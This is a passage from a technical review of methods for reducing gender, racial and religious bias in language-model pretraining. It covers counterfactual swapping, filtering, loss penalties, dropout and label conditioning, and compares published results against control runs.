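When swapped copies are added to a corpus, nearly every word occurs an even number of times and hardly any occurs exactly once, whereas many words occur only once in ordinary text. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, therefore propose counterfactual substitution, which swaps the group terms in each document with a probability of one half and keeps only one version. If 90% of the documents about engineers describe men, the expected share afterwards is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 50%, and the result is the same for any starting share. Swapping whole documents also keeps a person's pronouns consistent from one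 sentence to the next.

They also object to exempting named people from swapping. If a text says that Tom is a powerful executive and then calls him "he", the exemption leaves the copy identical to the original, so "he" is still linked to "executive". Their program swaps first names instead. It uses American birth records to pair the 2,500 most common names of each gender, matching names that are similarly common and similarly specific to one gender. Pairing "James" with the much rarer "Sybil" would make "Sybil" a new sign of maleness, because it would then appear mostly in contexts taken from men. A name recogniser keeps the program from swapping "rose" the flower or "mark" the verb.

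Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word vectors on each version of a large news corpus and ran WEAT, the association test described earlier. The table gives the effect sizes.

| Version of the text | Art and maths | Arts and sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| Copies, every listed word swapped | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Copies, words for named people left alone | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| Copies, first names swapped too | −0.49 | 0.34 |
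| Substitution, first names swapped too | −0.19 | 0.48 |

Most of the benefit disappeared when named people were left unchanged, but swapping their names more than restored it. The last two rows give little reason to prefer substitution to copying. The gains were smaller on Wikipedia, where the last method lowered the two scores only from 1.64 to 1.05 and from 1.51 to 1.37.

Swapping names introduces factual errors. A biography of Marie Curie would give her a man's first name and the pronoun "he", and the model would be trained on a false account of who discovered polonium. Adding swapped copies keeps the true version in the data, whereas substitution would leave only the false version of about half of the documents about Curie. The method suits text about anonymous people much better than text about historical figures, and a developer could reasonably exempt encyclopedias and history books.

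### Absurd swaps and how to catch them

A swapping list, like a list of neutral terms, ignores context. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, applied a popular swapping program to a woman's biography, and it changed "her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" to "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". In another biography, it changed "Laura" to "Anthony" and "her" to "his" but left "herself" unchanged because the word was not on its list.

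Tokpo and Calders' remedy is to train a model on repaired swaps. One language model finds words that look out of place after a swap, a second replaces them, and a classifier discards any sentence whose gender has not changed. A further model then learns to produce swaps from these examples. On biographies, its output had a GPT-2 perplexity of 59.7, against 59.8 for the word list with names (lower means more predictable text). On online comments, its output scored 92.8, against 100.8 for the original comments. Tokpo and Calders note that the comments contain many typing and grammar mistakes, so the lower perplexity suggests that the model also corrected some of these and changed more than gender.

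Görge and colleagues add checks before and after the swap. Their program skips any sentence that contains a year or a word such as "president", "war" or "died", because a swap there could introduce a historical error. A language model chooses the new word in 80% of cases, and the program picks one at random in the rest. The program then uses a second prompt to check whether the new sentence is grammatical and factually sound. One person judged 100 results from this method and from basic swapping, counting a correct decision to leave a sentence alone as a success.

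| Attribute | Correct decisions, basic → checked | Sentences changed, basic → checked | Imbalance score (DR), original → basic → checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40% → 77% | 190,000 → 80,000 | 0.216 → 0.121 → 0.080 |
| Age | 23% → 78% | 18,000 → 1,300 | 0.355 → 0.054 → 0.334 |
| Religion | 6% → 46% | 6,100 → 1,200 | 0.409 → 0.217 → 0.378 |

For gender, the checked version made fewer changes but produced a more even corpus. The basic version probably overshot, because it changed male terms to female ones with probability 0.5. That would lower the male share from 72% to 36% and give a DR of about 0.14 toward female terms.

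For age and religion, the checks rejected so many swaps that the imbalance hardly changed. Görge and colleagues explain that writers use "she" whether or not gender matters to the story, but tend to mention a religion only when it matters. In one of their examples, a Catholic school reportedly dismissed a teacher after she named her female partner in an obituary. The basic method turned the school into a "muni school", while the method with checks turned it into a "hindu school", which is better English but attributes the dismissal to a school of the wrong religion.

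The instructions to the language model may be part of the problem, since they give "The Jewish monk meditated daily" as an example of a good swap for a sentence about a Buddhist monk. Skipping sentences about presidents and senators also has a drawback, because it leaves the link between men and political power in place.

In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (February 2026), Parihar, Parde and colleagues try to make the copies read more like real text. They swap the gender words in news commentary and use Llama 3 8B to rephrase each sentence with more context. For each sentence, they then measure the uncertainty of the smaller model they want to correct. They group several rephrasings by meaning and average −log p over the groups, where p is a group's probability. One group with a probability of 1 gives a score of 0, and two groups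 at 0.5 each give 0.69. They drop the sentences with the highest scores, for example the top 30%.

Parihar and colleagues report that five fine-tuned models showed less bias without losing language ability, but they did not pretrain any of these models on the new text. The added context is also invented, so the new text is less faithful to the original than a plain swap would be. A small model might also be uncertain about a sentence because it reverses a stereotype, and the filter would then discard the most useful examples. Comparing the occupations in the kept and discarded sentences would show whether this happens.

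### Languages in which other words must agree

In Spanish, making "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer) feminine means changing all three words, to "la ingeniera experta". In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019) use a program that analyses a sentence's grammar, changes the gender of one noun, identifies which other words must change, and generates the new forms. To identify those words, a statistical model scores each pair of grammatically linked words, with a high score when their genders agree, and finds the most probable combination for the whole sentence.

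In Spanish, the best version found 74% of the words that needed a new gender. It handles "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer) poorly because it cannot detect that both nouns describe one man. Language models trained on the altered text still showed much less stereotyping. Zmigrod and colleagues measured the gap in probability between openings such as "El ingeniero bueno" and "La ingeniera buena" (the good engineer, male and female), and found that it shrank by a factor of 2.5 on average across four languages.

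Swapping words without such repairs often produces grammatical errors. Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, translated an English list into 193 Maltese word pairs and swapped them directly. In a sample of 200 new sentences, 25.5% contained grammatical errors. Even so, after a Maltese model was fine-tuned on this text, its CrowS-Pairs score moved from 55.4 to 49.2, close to the neutral value of 50. Bias benchmarks don't measure whether the training text is grammatical, so a team has to check that separately.

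### Tests that resemble the treatment

Reported reductions in bias vary widely, and the largest come from tests that closely match the swap. Lu and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on about 37,000 Wikipedia sentences and compared the probability of an occupation after "He is a" and "She is a". The average difference in log probability was 0.054, so one probability exceeded the other by about 5.5%. Simple swapping cut the difference by 85%, and the version with grammar and name exceptions cut it by 46%. The researchers expected simple swapping to do well because they had built their test sentences the same way.

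Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, continued pretraining BERT on swapped text. On their own measure, which compares pronoun probabilities in sentences about professions, the bias between "he" and "she" fell from 1.27 to 0.08. Galea and Borg's English results are more modest and less consistent. After training on swapped Wikipedia text, BERT's CrowS-Pairs score improved from 60.5 to 55.6, but its score on a sentence version of WEAT worsened from 0.620 to 0.752. In their discussion, Galea and Borg write that both scores fell, but their table shows that the WEAT score rose.

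Some of the improvement may not come from swapping. Görge and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on text with basic swaps and, separately, on similar text without swaps. On RedditBias, where negative scores indicate stereotyping, the model trained on swapped text scored −1.41 and the model trained on unswapped text scored −1.16. The unswapped text did at least as well, which a team could not have known without training the second model.

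### Swapping during pretraining

The Pythia experiment mentioned earlier, which lowered some gender-bias scores, swapped pronouns in only one direction. In 2023, Stella Biderman and others repeated the last 7% of pretraining for several Pythia models, and the last 21% for one of them, with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. Almost every gendered pronoun in the final stretch was therefore feminine, so the models may have learned to expect "she" whatever the occupation.

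In 2022, Rebecca Qian and others took a broader approach called perturbation augmentation. They trained a language model to change the gender, ethnicity or age of a person in a passage, and used it to rewrite a corpus at random. According to Trhlik and colleagues, pretraining RoBERTa on the rewritten corpus reduced bias substantially and improved performance slightly.

Trhlik and colleagues then compared this method with three others on one small model. Each run changed only the BabyLM training text and took about 30 GPU-hours, whereas an ordinary BERT takes more than 500. They averaged CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet into one bias score, and three tests of grammar and basic knowledge into one language-ability score. The published results are curves over training, so the table gives the direction and rough size of each change.

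| Change to the corpus | Bias | Language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Add a swapped copy of every sentence with a gender term | Clearly lower | Slower to develop, then close to the original |
| Control: add as many copies of random sentences | Slightly lower | A similar drop |
| Perturb gender and ethnicity | Lower than with swapped copies | Slightly higher |
| Rewrite toxic sentences with Llama 3.3 70B | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
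| Delete toxic sentences | Much lower | Slightly lower |
| Control: delete as many harmless sentences | A smaller fall than from deleting toxic ones | A similar drop |

The controls make this study more informative than most. Swapping enlarged the corpus by 59%, but every run lasted 140,000 steps, so the original model trained on each sentence about 20 times and the model with swapped copies only about 13 times. Adding random copies instead caused the same reduction, and it reproduced the drop in ability but little of the fall in bias. So balancing the genders itself seems to have reduced bias.

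A closer control for swapping would be to copy the gendered sentences unchanged, because random sentences contain fewer gender terms. This would show whether the swap itself matters. Toxic sentences probably name social groups more often than harmless ones do, so deleting them may also remove mentions of those groups. Deleting harmless sentences with the same number of group terms would separate the effect of removing toxicity from the effect of removing those mentions.

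Perturbation had the best overall result. The program cut the text into chunks of 128 tokens, picked a word in each that marked a person's gender or ethnicity, and used Qian's model to change it, trying other words if the text stayed the same. This altered 84.9% of the chunks. In 27.9% the new gender was non-binary, which usually means replacing "he" or "she" with "they". Part of the benefit may therefore come from something close to neutral replacement, and a run without the non-binary changes would show how much. Ethnicity changed in only 5.9% of the chunks. Trhlik and colleagues left out age because the model made too many mistakes with it.

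Rewriting toxic sentences with Llama had surprisingly little effect. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the model may have added its own style and biases to the corpus. Another possible reason is that they prompted the model to keep the original meaning, so a hostile claim could survive in polite wording.

Trhlik and colleagues repeated the swapping run with four random seeds and found similar curves each time. They report no such check for deletion, rewriting or perturbation, so the small gap between rewriting and the original could be chance. The scores come entirely from sentence likelihoods, and the model fills in blanks rather than writing text. They recommend small models like this one for exploring methods with little compute before testing them at full size. A useful next step would be to repeat the six changes with a small next-word model and count the characters in the stories it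 writes.

### Filters and the text they lose

The simplest filter is a word list. C4, a large web corpus, excludes every page that contains a word from a public list of obscene terms. This rule takes almost no computation, but it cannot distinguish an insult from a medical page or a support group. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and others found that the list had removed about 42% of the pages that a dialect model classed as African American English, compared with about 6% of those it classed as white American English. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were also among the most likely to be removed.

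A classifier scores the whole sentence, but because of the bias against African American English described earlier, it can still remove too much of the same groups' text. Lowering the threshold for deletion removes more abuse but also more harmless text.

Whether a developer deletes single sentences or whole pages matters as much as the filter's threshold. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sentences in one dialect and 0.2% in another. If the developer deletes only the flagged sentences, the difference is slight. If the developer deletes every 100-sentence page that contains a flagged sentence, the filter removes 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% of the harmless pages in the first dialect and 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ = 18% in the second, assuming that the errors are independent. Deleting single sentences avoids this but leaves gaps in a page's argument.

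Filters for stereotypes can also delete criticism of prejudice. Görge and colleagues' detector gave a score of 0.99 out of 1 to a report in which a woman says that a group included "racist, sexist, homophobic" people. The most openly bigoted sentences printed in their paper received the same score.

A developer can find such losses by counting how often group terms and dialects appear in both the deleted and the remaining text. If the filter removes 3% of all sentences but 15% of those that mention gay people, it is itself biased. Reading a hundred deleted sentences for each group would show how many should have been removed.

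### What a model loses when it never sees abuse

A model trained on no abusive text may fail to recognise abuse, which matters for building moderation tools. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Shayne Longpre and others in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas.

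Li and colleagues tested whether including toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to correct later. They pretrained versions of OLMo 1B on a fixed amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, plus enough posts from the abusive forum 4chan to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried to reduce the toxicity of each model's output, mainly through steering. This technique finds a direction in the model's internal activations that separates toxic from harmless text, then shifts the activations away from the toxic side as the model writes. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and the last column measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

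| Model | Toxicity on ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No 4chan, uncorrected | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, uncorrected | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| No 4chan, instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, instruction to be respectful | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| No 4chan, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |

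The last two rows are the fairest comparison. The model trained on 4chan was less toxic on the first test and about level on the second, with less damage to its language. Preference training showed the same pattern, with a ToxiGen score of 38.9 without 4chan and 27.5 with 10% 4chan data. With fine-tuning on good examples, the difference was much smaller, 39.3 against 37.6. Steering became less effective again when the share of 4chan data rose above about 10%.

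Li and colleagues attribute this to a model having more concepts than dimensions in which to represent them, so that rare concepts share directions with others. On this account, if toxicity is rare in the corpus, suppressing it also disturbs unrelated abilities. Consistent with this, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal values recognised toxic text more accurately when 4chan made up 25% of the models' training data, but only by about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points on average.

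These results concern toxicity and do not show that training on stereotypes makes them easier to remove. They also depend on the correction, because without it the model trained with 4chan text was the most toxic in the table. Filtering is therefore still the safer choice for a base model that others will adapt. A company that controls the finished assistant can consider keeping some toxic text, but the best amount for a model of this size trained on 20 billion tokens may not be best for a larger one.

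### Choosing between the methods

Developers can also combine these methods. Görge and colleagues remove strong stereotypes first and swap group terms only in the remaining sentences, so that swapping does not turn a stereotype about one group into the same stereotype about another. A developer could also use neutral terms for job titles in general statements, swap the gender of anonymous people, and leave text about named people and history unchanged. Nobody appears to have pretrained a model on text edited with such a combination.

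| | Swapping group terms | Removing text | Neutral replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fidelity** | Keeps the sentence's structure but changes who did what; risky for named people, history and religion | Leaves the remaining text intact; loses all the information in the rest, including quotations and criticism | Usually keeps the facts but drops gender; singular "they" can hide who is meant |
| **Cost** | Little computation with a word list, much more with checks by a language model; copies enlarge the corpus | One pass with a word list or classifier; may lose text by and about minorities, and some ability to recognise abuse | Little computation with a word list; a person must check the pairs and a sample of the changes |
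| **Evidence from pretraining** | Lower bias than a control with random copies, over four seeds in one small model (Trhlik and colleagues) | Lower bias than a control with random deletions in the same small model; easier correction when some toxic text stays (Li and colleagues) | Word vectors only; the language-model studies fine-tuned existing models |
| **Best suited to** | Anonymous people in everyday roles | Abuse with little other content | Job titles and statements about people in general |

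## Changing how the model is trained

A developer who needs to keep the corpus unchanged can change the training run. They can add a penalty to the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) whenever the model favours one group's terms. They can also use dropout, which disables random parts of the model at each step and may weaken the links the model learns between gender and occupation. Or they can label each training sentence as acceptable or not, and later ask the model for acceptable text.

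### Penalising unequal probabilities

Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, added a penalty that is zero when the model gives both words of every listed pair the same probability. At each position in the text,

penalty = (1/G) × Σ |log(P(fᵢ) / P(mᵢ))|

total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty

Here G is the number of pairs, fᵢ and mᵢ are the female and male words of pair i, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the list contains two pairs. After "The nurse said that", the model assigns a probability of 0.40 to "she", 0.10 to "he", and 0.001 each to "woman" and "man". The penalty is (log 4 + log 1) / 2 = 0.69, and with λ at 0.5 it adds 0.35 to the loss. If "she" and "he" each had a probability of 0.25, the penalty would be zero.

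The prediction loss has the opposite effect, because "she" follows more often in the corpus. In the simplest case, "he" and "she" are the only listed pair and the only possible next words. If "she" is correct in a share s of cases, and s is above one half, the total loss is lowest when P(she) is s − λ or 0.5, whichever is higher. When s is 0.8, a weight λ of 0.1 lowers P(she) to 0.7, and a weight of 0.3 or more lowers it to 0.5.

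The same thing happens when the text has already established the person's gender. After "Marie Curie said that", s is close to 1, so a weight of 0.3 lowers the probability of "she" to about 0.7, and a weight of 0.5 makes "she" and "he" about equally likely. Qian and colleagues suggest a version that penalises only biased uses, but they did not build one.

They tested the penalty on a small recurrent network, an older kind of language model, trained on 8.25 million tokens of Daily Mail articles. Both bias measures in the table are average log ratios, where 0 means no difference. The first compares how likely male and female terms are after openings such as "The doctor is a". The second compares how often other words appear near male and female terms in text the model generated.

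| Training | Gap between paired terms | Gender association of other words | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.447 | 0.531 | 117.8 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.111 | 0.492 | 118.6 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.312 | 120.3 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.000 | 0.218 | 121.0 |
| Swapped copies of the text | 0.703 | 0.208 | 118.0 |
| Swapped copies and penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.205 | 118.0 |

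In the second row, a weight of 0.01 removed 92% of the gap between the paired terms but only 7% of the association in the model's own writing, so measuring only the listed pairs would make the method look far more effective than it is. This is probably because neither word of a pair is likely at most positions, and the model can equalise their probabilities there without making its predictions much worse. Where "he" or "she" is likely to come next, a small penalty barely changes the prediction.

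With λ at 1, the association in generated text fell by 59% and perplexity rose by 2.7%. Part of that fall comes from the model writing about more women overall. After correcting for this, the fall was 46%. Training on swapped copies did slightly better with almost no increase in perplexity, and adding the penalty to them changed the result only from 0.208 to 0.205. Unlike the swapped copies, the penalty does not enlarge the corpus, so training takes less time.

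The weight given to a bias penalty needs careful tuning. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, penalised the part of each word vector that lies along a gender direction. Increasing the penalty's weight reduced bias up to an optimal value, beyond which the model became unstable and its perplexity rose.

A more recent version works on larger models that have already been pretrained. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) penalises masked models such as BERT when their predicted gender split for a profession departs from 50–50. Measured bias fell by more than 98%, but the penalty trains the model to reduce this same measure. Prediction loss on other text rose by between 2.3% and 14.5%, with the largest increases in BERT-large. For a model with a loss of 2, a 14.5% increase would raise perplexity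 by about a third. Scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, stayed about the same.

### Breaking up clusters of related words

Equalising "he" and "she" does not directly change how the model represents "nurse" or "pink". In *He is very intelligent, she is very beautiful?*, Garimella, Amarnath and colleagues (2021) continued BERT's pretraining with an equalising penalty, then examined which words still had similar representations. "Delicate", "pink", "beautiful", "nurse" and "receptionist" clustered together near the female terms, and "entrepreneurs", "arrogant" and "bodyguard" clustered together near the male terms.

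Their declustering penalty targets these words. The program first finds the words whose representations lie furthest towards "she" and furthest towards "he". It then compares the total probability of the two sets:

declustering penalty = λ × |log(Σ P(female-marked words) / Σ P(male-marked words))|

If the female-marked words have a total probability of 0.30 in the blank of "She is very …" and the male-marked words have 0.10, the penalty with λ at 1 is log 3 = 1.10. The penalty depends only on these totals, so "beautiful" could remain the most probable word as long as male-marked words such as "arrogant" gained enough probability to balance it.

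Garimella and colleagues used BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters, and up to a million sentences from each of three sources. Each run took about five hours on one GPU. The table gives the average effect size on a sentence version of WEAT, where lower means less bias. The original BERT scored 0.355 for gender and 0.236 for race.

| Text for further pretraining | Gender: no penalty → equalising → both penalties | Race: no penalty → equalising → both penalties |
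|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.352 → 0.135 → 0.100 | 0.490 → 0.368 → 0.314 |
| Wikipedia | 0.473 → 0.173 → 0.422 | 0.206 → 0.132 → 0.284 |
| Brown corpus (mixed genres) | 0.373 → 0.255 → 0.172 | 0.396 → 0.222 → 0.274 |

Equalising lowered the score in all six cases. Adding declustering lowered it further in three and raised it in the other three, so these results give little reason to add it by default. Further training on news doubled the race score without a penalty, and the score stayed above its original level even with both penalties.

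The race results also suffer from a poor list of six word pairs, including "slave–manager", "homeless–leader" and "musician–executive". Making "slave" and "manager" equally likely does not make a model treat Black and white people alike, and it distorts what the model learns about both words. Garimella and colleagues acknowledge that few words other than its name define a racial group.

Crowdworkers' judgements were more favourable for gender. They marked 28% of the original BERT's sentence completions as biased against women, and only 4% of the retrained model's as the more biased against either gender. Agreement between the workers was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.279. Retraining appears to reduce the model's ability only slightly, although the evidence is indirect. When the retrained BERT was used in a summarising system, a standard score for overlap with human summaries fell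 from 40.7 to 40.2.

Penalties can also remove facts. Garimella and colleagues trained the summariser to avoid adjectives and adverbs that occur unevenly with the two groups. In one example, the ordinary summary reports that women received 40 lashes for breaking an Islamic State dress code, but the new one omits this. They present the omission as an improvement because the statement might offend, but readers lose the information.

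For groups that do not form pairs, a developer can train on sentences instead. Saravanan, Mullick and colleagues (2023), in *FineDeb*, used sentences that differ only in a group term, with seven options for religion. Their loss is the distance between two differences:

loss = distance(S₁ − S₂, W₁ − W₂)

S₁ and S₂ represent the two sentences, and W₁ and W₂ the two group terms. The loss is zero when the sentences differ only as much as the terms do. BERT-base's StereoSet stereotype score fell from 60.3 to 53.3 for gender and from 59.7 to 50.4 for religion, but its language modelling score also fell, by 6.5 and 10.1 points respectively. On CrowS-Pairs, the race score worsened from 62.3 to 65.2.

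### Raising dropout

Dropout sets a random share of a model's internal values to zero at each training step. BERT applies it to the hidden values in each layer and to the attention weights, which determine how much each word's representation draws on the other words. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, reasoned that attention reinforces associations between words in a sentence, so interrupting attention might weaken gendered associations. If the link between "nurse" and a masked "she" is missing in some training steps, the model gains less from relying on that link and has to use other clues.

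This mechanism does not distinguish stereotypes from useful knowledge. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023) points out that the mechanism may also stop a model from learning desirable associations, such as between "mother" and "she".

Webster and colleagues trained BERT Large, which has 334 million parameters, for another 100,000 steps on Wikipedia. They raised dropout from 10% to 15% for attention and to 20% for hidden values, the best of several combinations. For comparison, they pretrained a second model from scratch on text with swapped copies. The first two measures in the table show how closely the model's choices follow women's share of each occupation, where 0 means not at all.

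| Measure | Original | Higher dropout | Swapped copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender correlation, deciding whom a pronoun refers to | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Gender correlation, judging sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Gender-linked completions per template, with first names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Accuracy, deciding whom a pronoun refers to | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy, judging sentence similarity | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

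Dropout's main advantage is that it needs no word list. It greatly reduced the associations with first names, which the swapping list did not cover. It also lowered accuracy more than swapping did, and the similarity result varied widely between fine-tuning runs. Neither method reduced the gender gap in classifying biographies. Some of the benefit may come from the additional training, which the original model did not receive.

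Later tests found smaller or inconsistent effects. When Galea and Borg applied dropout to English BERT, its CrowS-Pairs score improved from 60.5 to 57.2. A Maltese model's score improved from 55.4 to 53.9, but its result on the sentence version of WEAT worsened from 0.530 to 0.737. In a comparison cited by Saravanan and colleagues, BERT's StereoSet gender score was almost the same with dropout (60.7) as without it (60.3). Trhlik and colleagues compared several methods on already pretrained models, BERT and two BabyLM models. Dropout reduced bias only slightly, while a debiasing loss reduced bias the most but also harmed the models' abilities the most.

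The harm from using dropout throughout pretraining is now clearer than the benefit. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) pretrained BERT and Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with different dropout rates. The models without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout only in the first 35% of training also hurt performance. Large models are usually trained on each text only once, so they have little need for dropout to prevent overfitting, its original purpose.

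Liu and colleagues did not measure bias, but they released their models, so anyone could score them on stereotype pairs without training new ones. They suspect that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, which would make the fact harder to edit. One of the two editing methods they tried did work better on models trained without dropout. A stereotype stored in several places might also be harder to remove.

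### Training on labelled text

Labels let a model learn from unwanted text without producing it by default. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored each sentence with the toxicity classifier Detoxify and put a "good" or "bad" label in front of it. The model then learns to predict the labels and sentences in sequence, by maximising

log P(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

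where xᵢ is a sentence and cᵢ its label. To generate text, the developer starts with the "good" label. The model also predicts labels for later sentences, so the developer has to prevent it from choosing "bad".

Suppose 100 sentences in a corpus begin "The new neighbours are". The classifier labels 40 of them bad, and 36 of those continue with an insult. It labels the other 60 good, although 3 of those also continue with an insult. A model trained without the labels learns to continue with an insult 39% of the time. A model trained with them learns to do so 90% of the time after "bad" and 5% after "good".

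Korbak and colleagues pretrained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, using labels throughout. The average toxicity of its output was 0.0011, 92% lower than the 0.0141 from ordinary training. It was slightly better than the ordinary model at predicting the last word of a passage and nearly matched it on GLUE, but its output was somewhat less varied. Deleting toxic documents instead also reduced toxicity, but with a greater loss of accuracy. Introducing labels only for the last half or the last tenth of training worked less well.

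The same classifier scored the output, which is also a weakness of Shao and colleagues' rewriting experiment. The model's replies also kept getting more toxic over ten rounds in which another model searched for prompts that provoke abuse, though they stayed far less toxic than the ordinary model's.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested a related method at larger scale in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put each document's web domain before its text and pretrained models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. Prompting the 1.6-billion-parameter model for text from Wikipedia made its output several times less toxic. The same prompt also reduced toxicity in a model trained without domain labels, so training with the labels accounts for only part of the effect.

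Labelling did not reduce general ability in these models. The 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on ten tasks with labelling and 55.7% with ordinary training. But this depended on leaving the labels out of the last 10% of training. A model trained only on labelled text scored 28.8% on a set of hard science questions when the prompt had no label, compared with 42.7% for the ordinary model. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial text that labels helped on tasks with long prompts but not on those with short ones.

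*Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning marker at random positions in unsafe text only. When the model writes, a search procedure discards continuations likely to lead to the marker. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varies when such measures begin and tests how often attacks on the resulting assistants succeed.

These experiments concern toxicity and safety, and labeling social bias would be harder. A developer would need a classifier for stereotypes, and any stereotype it missed would be labeled acceptable. The detector by Görge and colleagues often missed them. Labels on single sentences also cannot correct an imbalance across the corpus. If 90% of the engineers in the acceptable sentences are men, a model asked for acceptable text will still mostly portray engineers as men.

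A label also makes the unwanted text easier to request. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), which studied models with 1.5 billion parameters, warns that models trained with such context are easier to steer towards harmful output as well. This risk matters most for a base model that others can download.

### When to leave the text intact

Changing the training run makes sense when the exact wording matters, as in court records, historical newspapers or text whose licence forbids alteration. Labels suit this case best, since the model still trains on the quotations and slurs and can learn to recognise them. But the developer has to control how the model generates text and needs a reliable classifier for what the labels mark.

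An equalising penalty suits problems where the group terms are few, form clear pairs and should be equally likely in most contexts. English pronouns after job titles come close to meeting these conditions, but terms for race and religion do not. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have pretrained a large language model from scratch with an equalising or declustering penalty, so a team that wants to use one should first try it in a small model, alongside a run on swapped text. The team should leave some related words, such as "nurse" and "receptionist", out of the penalty and check whether their associations fall along with those of the listed pairs.

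## Checking whether the mitigation worked

A bias score can fall after an edit because the model trained for longer, because of chance, or because the model got worse at language. It can also fall for the group a team had in mind and rise for another. A team can test for these possibilities in eight steps:

1. Decide before training which results would lead to rejecting the edit.
2. Train a control model on the unedited text with the same budget.
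3. Score both models for every group, including those the edit did not target.
4. Check whether other words still reveal the group.
5. Check for bias in later tasks that the main score misses.
6. Repeat both runs with several random seeds.
7. Compare the general ability of the two models.
8. Have people check a sample of the edited text for changes in meaning.

The last step doesn't require a trained model, so a team can do it early and avoid training on a badly edited corpus.

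### Train a control on the unedited text

The control model should have the same starting parameters, number of training steps and settings as the model trained on edited text. If the edit deletes sentences, the same number of randomly chosen sentences should be removed from the control's training text, as in the BabyLM experiments.

Görge and colleagues show how much a control can change the conclusion. They fine-tuned three models on versions of Small Heap, training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones fixed. One version had neutral terms and pronouns, taken from Bartl and Leavy's work. For two others, they removed strong stereotypes and swapped some male terms for female ones, using the basic swap described earlier in one and the checked swap in the other. The control text was unedited and about the same size as the swapped versions. They tested only the gender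 edits, so the effect of their age and religion edits on a model is unknown.

The table gives their results on four bias benchmarks and on HellaSwag, which tests general ability by having the model pick the most plausible continuation of a short text. The best score is 0 on RedditBias and BBQ and 50 on CrowS-Pairs. On HONEST, lower scores are better.

| Model and test | Untouched | Control | Neutral terms | Basic swaps | Checked swaps |
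|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 0.6B:** RedditBias | −1.42 | −1.17 | −1.00 | −1.43 | −1.52 |
| HONEST | 15.8% | 18.2% | 13.2% | 17.8% | 19.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 52.5 | 51.3 | 55.0 | 56.6 | 53.8 |
| BBQ | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.196 | 0.080 | 0.001 |
| HellaSwag | 37.5% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 37.2% | 37.4% |
| **Llama 3.2 1B:** RedditBias | −1.24 | −0.80 | −0.99 | −1.20 | −1.08 |
| HONEST | 20.8% | 14.6% | 21.4% | 14.8% | 15.9% |
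| CrowS-Pairs | 63.8 | 64.4 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| BBQ | 0.112 | 0.065 | −0.049 | 0.059 | 0.050 |
| HellaSwag | 47.7% | 44.5% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.2% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B:** RedditBias | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.47 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| HONEST | 14.7% | 12.4% | 14.6% | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 64.1 | 60.3 | 64.1 | 63.1 | 62.5 |
| BBQ | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.155 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| HellaSwag | 60.0% | 53.6% | 54.9% | 54.0% | 54.6% |

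Across the four bias benchmarks and three models, the checked swaps, basic swaps and neutral terms each scored better than the control, which used unedited text, in only 4 of 12 comparisons, fewer than the 6 expected by chance. The edits look useful only when compared with the untouched models, where they scored better in 9, 8 and 7 of 12 comparisons respectively. On BBQ, for example, basic swaps improved the largest model's score from 0.112 to 0.056, but unedited text improved it to 0.016.

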